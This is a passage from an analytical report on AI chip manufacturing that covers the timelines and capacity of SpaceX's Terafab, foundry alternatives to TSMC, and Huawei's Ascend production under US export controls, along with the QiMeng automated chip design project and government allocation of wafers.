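Reports disagree about how far construction of the main plant has got. Origo cites the data firm Dodge Construction Network, which counted it among projects that started in October. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026), a Russian article, describes photographs of new buildings on the site. But in early December, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that SpaceX had filed permits as its construction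 period opened. Workers may have begun preparing the site, but there is no sign of a finished cleanroom.

SpaceX's legal commitments are also much smaller than its plans. Its tax agreement with the county requires it to invest $5 billion by the end of 2030, less than a third of the announced first phase. In its May share-offering documents, SpaceX said Terafab was in the "very early stages" and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project.

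### Who supplies the manufacturing process

*Intel, TSMC и Micron отказали Маску в покупке заводов для производства ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the South Korean outlet The Elec, reports that Musk first tried to buy existing manufacturing capacity from Intel, TSMC and Micron, but all three refused. Terafab has since turned to equipment suppliers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research.

Intel joined the project in April and promised to help design, make and package chips at scale (The Next Web, 2026). Musk plans to use Intel's 14A process, a 1.4-nanometre-class technology that he expects to be fairly mature by the time Terafab needs it. This should save his companies years of research, but it ties their schedule to Intel's. Intel also has reasons to sell 14A to other customers, so the process itself wouldn't give SpaceX a lasting advantage.

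In October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was also discussing using part of Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. He insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab it used. Musk says his companies will build and operate the plant themselves, though TSMC might lease part of it. Tom's Hardware thinks sharing the plant would be extremely complicated if Terafab used Intel's process.

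### Whether Terafab can start by 2028

SpaceX's schedule allows about 20 months from the start of its construction period in December 2026 to volume production. This would be faster than TSMC managed with Fab 18 in Taiwan.

| If Terafab takes as long as | Date |
|---|---|
| SpaceX's own plan | Volume production in the third quarter of 2028 |
| TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan | Volume production in spring 2029 |
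| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Volume production in summer 2030 |
| Wei's general estimate | Full ramp between late 2029 and late 2031 |

Even the Arizona comparison may be too optimistic, because TSMC was installing a process it already ran in Taiwan, while Terafab would start with new staff and a new process. Terafab would also make and package processors and memory in the same plant. Chip companies usually separate this work because each product needs different steps. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026), Musk has no background in chip production and a history of overpromising. EMSNow's *TSMC on Terafab* reports that in the spring his own target was around 2029.

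At TSMC's annual meeting in June, Wei wished Terafab "good luck" and said it would take "quite long" (KrASIA, *tsmc not afraid of competition as ceo wishes elon musk good luck*). He has a commercial interest in discouraging competitors, but the record in Arizona supports his estimate.

SpaceX could still do better than the industry expects. It is spending heavily, it has a site with plenty of space and water, and Intel's engineers know how to run advanced fabs. But TSMC's delay came from a shortage of people who could install the machines, and Terafab will need to hire the same kind of people while TSMC is building more fabs in nearby Arizona.

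### How much compute Terafab could add

The first phase will probably be much smaller than Musk's targets suggest. TSMC's original Arizona plan budgeted $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month. At that price, $16.8 billion would pay for 28,000 wafers a month. Newer processes cost more, and Terafab also has to pay for memory and packaging lines, so its actual capacity could be well below that.

The long-term plan is far more ambitious, and Musk has talked about starting at 100,000 wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year. That is three times as many advanced logic wafers as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used for AI chips in 2025, and close to the 120,000 a month that TSMC plans to reach on N2 by the end of 2026. If SpaceX achieved this and kept all the chips, it could gain far more compute than any AI-assisted design has given a lab so far.

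Its AI models might get only part of that compute, though. Musk intends many of the chips for Tesla's robots and self-driving taxis. Construction Dive reports that about 20% of the output would be for uses on Earth and the rest for space, including data centers in orbit. SpaceX would have to launch and operate those data centers before their chips could help xAI's models, and it hasn't shown it can do so on a large scale.

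### Testing new designs faster

Musk argues that Terafab will also improve chips more quickly. The Austin fab would make the lithography masks, which carry the circuit patterns, then produce, test and package the chips in one building. He says this will create an "incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design".

A small research fab could shorten the loop, mostly by avoiding the queues of a busy commercial fab. If Tesla kept its fab lightly loaded, an experimental wafer could move quickly from one step to the next. Putting everything in one building would save less time, because moving wafers between sites takes days, while making them takes months.

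Suppose a test run takes 16 weeks at a foundry and 8 in the research fab. Engineers using the research fab could then test six successive designs a year instead of three. If AI can analyse the results and revise the design within a few days, nearly all the delay is in the fab, so halving fab time almost doubles the speed of design and testing. This could become an important advantage for an AI developer with strong design models, although nobody has shown it working yet.

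The research fab would make too few wafers to supply a frontier lab, so SpaceX would still need the main plant or a foundry to mass-produce the improved design. If the research fab and the production factory used different processes, engineers would have to redo much of the layout and testing.

### Hiring Intel or Samsung

A lab that wants to avoid TSMC's queue could pay Intel or Samsung to reserve a production line, or help one of them fund a new fab in return for its output. Either would be easier than building its own fab. Intel and Samsung are the only companies besides TSMC that make 2-nanometre-class logic chips, and both want more customers.

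EMSNow reports that Samsung made Musk a similar suggestion, offering Tesla more capacity at its new fab in Taylor, Texas, as an alternative to Terafab. Tesla already has a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung, almost the same amount as Terafab's first phase. For that money Samsung supplies finished wafers, and Tesla doesn't have to find EUV machines or train thousands of workers.

Under the arrangement, a lab that uses TSMC today would have to adapt its chip to a different process and bear part of the loss if yields were poor. Even experienced manufacturers can run late. Intel's new plant in Ohio has had several delays, according to Construction Dive.

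Even so, a large prepayment could give a lab exclusive use of a line for several years. Its rivals could respond by funding their own lines. That money would help Intel or Samsung improve processes that they sell to everyone, so exclusive capacity would matter more than exclusive technology.

Terafab may also help TSMC's other customers. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* suggests the project could be a bluff to make TSMC expand faster. Whatever Musk intended, by October TSMC was sending teams to Texas to look for new sites. If it builds there, any lab that buys its wafers could benefit.

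### Could robots build a fab in months?

Musk connects Terafab with AI systems that could do physical work, run experiments and manage laboratories. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought likewise think very advanced AI might find ways to cut delays in factory construction. If they are right, building a fab in the 2030s could take much less time than it does today.

TSMC's experience in Arizona provides some support for this view. The company lost time there because it couldn't find enough skilled installers. Once one robot could install a chipmaking machine, thousands of other robots could run the same software, so this kind of shortage might disappear. Robots could also work around the clock, and AI could help with the yield problems that appear later.

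But a lab's robots wouldn't speed up the companies that supply its machines. ASML buys mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, and each of these companies has suppliers of its own. If nine out of ten parts arrived ten times as fast but the last still took two years, the finished machine would still take two years. A fab also needs chemicals, spare parts and hundreds of other machines.

Every important supplier would therefore have to automate before fabs could be built in months. That could happen if capable robots became cheap and widely available, but then rival labs and TSMC could use them too. The lab that first developed the robots would benefit most by keeping them to itself, but that would also make its suppliers hardest to speed up.

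A lab could try to solve this by lending its robots to ASML in return for priority on the extra machines. If ASML doubled its 2024 output and the lab took all 44 extra machines, those machines could equip fabs for about 165,000 wafers a month under the earlier assumptions, more than TSMC's N2 target for the end of 2026. The lab would still need a manufacturing process and years of orders for other equipment. It would also have to persuade ASML to rely on one customer for half of its EUV sales and to send none of the extra machines to TSMC, Samsung or Intel.

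## Huawei and SMIC: chip design without access to TSMC

A lab without its own fab can also lose access to its foundry for political reasons. This happened to Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI accelerators. Huawei was clearly a capable designer, since in 2020 it and Apple were the first companies to sell phones with chips from TSMC's new 5-nanometre process. In May of that year, the US government barred foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's designs without a licence, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. According to Tom's Hardware, US rules keep Huawei out of both TSMC's advanced nodes and its CoWoS packaging lines.

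Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading foundry. The Dutch government hasn't allowed ASML to ship any of its EUV machines to China, so SMIC prints its finest layers with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can't print such dense patterns in one pass, so each of those layers takes several. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one, which probably lowers the yield (TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper).

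The US rules took years to have their full effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. In principle, that was enough for all of the estimated 1.3 million Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Huawei also stockpiled foreign HBM. The US announced tighter HBM controls in December 2024, and Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in the month before companies had to comply. Huawei did not have to rely mainly on Chinese factories for its processors until 2026.

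### How the Ascend compares with Nvidia's chips

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR is for reading prompts, and the 950DT, due at the end of 2026, is for training models and generating answers. Epoch AI puts the 950DT at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. An older estimate put its predecessor, the 910C, at 60% of an H100. The new chip therefore appears to be not much faster than the old one, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

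Manufacturing is a likely reason. Each 910C has two processor dies of about 665 mm², and TSMC made many of the dies used. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut each die to about 400 mm², probably to improve the yield. About 45% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 26% of the larger ones, under the simple yield formula used earlier for TSMC and the same invented defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre. SMIC's real yields aren't public, but Patel and colleagues call them poor.

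The table below compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300. The speeds and the B300's price are from Epoch AI. The 950DT's price is from September, when Huawei raised it to more than 250,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 6.8 times |
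| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB per second | 8 TB per second | 2 times |
| Approximate price | $37,000 | $40,000 | |
| Speed per dollar | | | 6 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | | | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT would cost $20,000, a price at which it would match the other chip's bandwidth per dollar. Because of the memory shortage, it no longer does.

The speed gap will probably grow to about 17.5 times in 2027, because Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's N3 process, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best process. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025)), and expects each to be twice as fast as the one before. Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies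 or more dies per package.

### How many Ascends Huawei can make

Estimates for 2025 agree closely, but those for 2026 differ by a factor of five.

| Year | Estimate by | Ascend accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 |
| 2026, without more foreign HBM | Patel and colleagues, in September 2025 | About 300,000 |
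| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million |

The two estimates differ mostly in how they treat memory. Patel and colleagues counted only accelerators with HBM and assumed that Huawei's stock of foreign HBM would run out. Epoch AI also includes 750,000 950PRs, which it thinks use slower memory that China can make in large amounts, and 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. For accelerators with Chinese HBM, the estimates are close, at 240,000 for Epoch AI and 250,000 to 300,000 for Patel and colleagues.

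Even these numbers may be too high. As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Huawei sells the 950 with what it calls its own HBM but hasn't revealed who makes it. It has also told some customers to find their own HBM (Stan (2026), *HBM smuggling*, citing The Information). Huawei plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of current Samsung and SK hynix chips (TechNode (2026), *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*), but it would still need a factory that could make it.

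Processor dies are less scarce than HBM. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. However, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) forecasts that output of the 950PR will fall short of demand, and cites SMIC's limited capacity and weak yields. Both could be right, because the 950PR doesn't seem to need HBM, so SMIC's wafer supply can limit its output instead.

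Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's.

### Designing around weak chips and scarce memory

The 950PR is Huawei's best example of design making up for a manufacturing problem. When a model reads a prompt, it does many calculations on each piece of data, so slow memory matters less than it does when the model writes an answer. Huawei could therefore give the 950PR slower memory and save its HBM for the 950DT. OpenAI avoided such a split with Jalapeño because splitting the work between two kinds of chip can leave some idle. Huawei accepts the idle chips because the split lets it make twice as many accelerators.

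Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has acknowledged that a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip, but he claims that Huawei's largest systems are the most powerful in the world (IEEE ComSoc). These systems use a lot of electricity. Matching the peak speed of 72 B300s takes 486 Ascend 950s, which all need power, cooling and network links.

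Training a large model requires many chips to work closely together, so bigger clusters help. But connecting chips doesn't increase the number Huawei can make. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 accelerators and would have the peak speed of about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

Software can reduce the work each chip has to do. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, explains several methods. Storing a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory bandwidth it needs. Combining several operations into one kernel avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. The Chinese lab DeepSeek worked with Huawei to tune its V4 model for Ascend chips, so Huawei's engineers could concentrate on the few kernels that V4 uses most. With an input of a million tokens, V4 needs 27% as much calculation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model.

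For long inputs, that cut helps almost as much as the fourfold improvement Huawei plans for its chips by 2028. It required no new factory, but it doesn't help Huawei catch up with Nvidia for long, because DeepSeek released V4's weights openly and other labs can use the same ideas on better chips.

Huawei is working on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, made on a much denser TSMC process.

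### QiMeng: automated design on an older process

QiMeng is a Chinese Academy of Sciences project that aims to automate the whole design of a processor and its software. In *QiMeng*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the physical difficulty of shrinking transistors below 7 nanometres as one reason for the project. They hope automated design can beat human designers on the same manufacturing process. They don't mention export controls, but this approach would suit a company that has lost access to TSMC.

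The first QiMeng processor came from a program that saw only examples of inputs and correct outputs, with no description of the circuit. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, describe how it works:

1. The program guesses that each output is always 0 or always 1.
2. It checks the guess against random examples.
3. If the guess is wrong, it splits the problem in two according to the value of one input bit and guesses again for each half.
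4. It merges parts of the circuit that behave identically, to keep the design small.

The program designed the chip's logic in under five hours, while a comparable human design took about 5,000 hours of work. The chip, manufactured in 2021, ran Linux at 300 MHz and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX from 1991.

The second processor can execute several instructions at once by predicting the data that later instructions will need. It was about 380 times as fast as the first and comparable to the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor from the 2010s. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CPU-v2*, tested it on a reconfigurable chip and in simulation while they prepared a version for a 28-nanometre process. The processor's predictor found 94% of the opportunities for parallel work that a human-designed one found.

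This was rapid progress, but it doesn't show that AI design can overcome an old manufacturing process. The second processor only roughly matched a human design that was about ten years old. Both of the project's processors were simple general-purpose chips rather than AI accelerators, and the project's language model played no part in designing either.

Zhang and colleagues report one clear improvement over manual designs, in which their software divided a processor's work into stages in a way that raised throughput by 37%. If Huawei could make every Ascend 37% faster in the same way, the computing power it produces would rise from just under 4% of Nvidia's to a little over 5%.

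QiMeng's translation tool may be more useful in the short term. It converts programs between Nvidia's CUDA language and the languages used by other chips, including those from Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip company. When it translated CUDA programs for Cambricon's chips, 92% gave correct results, compared with 48% for OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. This could make it easier for Chinese labs to switch away from Nvidia's chips, but it wouldn't increase the supply of Chinese ones.

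### Does access to factories matter more than design?

Manufacturing explains only part of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Nvidia's B300 has about twice as much processor area as Huawei's Ascend 950 but is almost seven times as fast. Denser transistors explain some of the remaining difference, but Epoch AI also lists differences in the design of the calculating units, clock speed and power, so Nvidia may also be better at designing chips.

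Huawei's history is a fairer test because it compares one designer with and without TSMC. Huawei went from sharing TSMC's newest process with Apple to using one with half the density of N3. It had to shrink its AI processors, and most of its output in 2024 and 2025 depended on dies it got from TSMC. Huawei's design methods have not made up for losing access to TSMC, so in this case a good factory mattered more than design skill.

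AI-assisted design would have to become far better to reverse that. If AI doubled the speed of every Ascend without using more wafers or memory, Huawei would still produce less than 8% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. More memory alone wouldn't be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

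The quality of Chinese AI models seems to contradict this. In most comparisons, the best of them are only months behind the best American models, although Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's.

Imported chips probably explain much of the difference. Until about the end of 2024, Nvidia supplied most of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used, and those chips still work. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware, and that trying to use Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. Chinese labs can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers or buy smuggled ones. Since January 2026, the US government has considered export licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case (*Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net).

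It's hard to say how much of the remaining success comes from efficient software. DeepSeek V4 now runs on Ascends, but running a model is easier than training one. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which should better test how far a lab can get with Chinese chips. At 8-bit precision, 160,000 of them would have about 3.5% of the peak speed of the one million TPUs that Google has promised Anthropic, if all of those were Ironwoods.

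Labs with models of similar quality can also have very different amounts of computing power. A lab with a twenty-fifth of its rival's compute might train a model that is nearly as good, but it could run far fewer copies to serve customers or do research.

### When a government chooses who gets the wafers

TSMC makes its customers more equal only as long as governments let it serve them all. The US rules showed that a government can cut off one company without cutting off others in the same country. TSMC still made processors for the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi in 2025, five years after Huawei's exclusion.

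Huawei's exclusion from TSMC also created a second shared foundry. SMIC makes chips for both Huawei and Cambricon, and it can give Cambricon more wafers only by adjusting its commitments to other customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei sells its Ascend chips to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which compete in AI. Chinese labs therefore share suppliers much as American labs do, though their chips are worse.

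A government could go further and steer capacity to one favoured lab. Suppose five equally good labs each get 20% of a foundry's wafers, and the government gives one of them 60% and the others 10% each. The favoured lab would add 1.5 times as much compute each year as its four rivals together. With an equal share of wafers, it would need a chip six times as good as theirs to do the same.

Patel and colleagues describe a milder version of this in China, where the government tends to concentrate resources on a few national champions, currently Huawei in chips. Huawei supplies many customers, so supporting it is different from giving one AI lab priority. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 accelerators would equal half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but this may be an ordinary commercial deal with a lab that helped make Huawei's chips more attractive.

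The United States could use its influence over TSMC in a similar way. Marciniak argues that control of such bottlenecks can give states power that doesn't come directly from military strength. But favouring one American lab would take wafers from Nvidia, Apple and other large American companies, which would fight the decision. It might also be less effective than it seems, since the other labs could still buy or rent finished accelerators. The US government has had to restrict finished accelerators as well as foundry services, chipmaking machines and HBM to hold back China.
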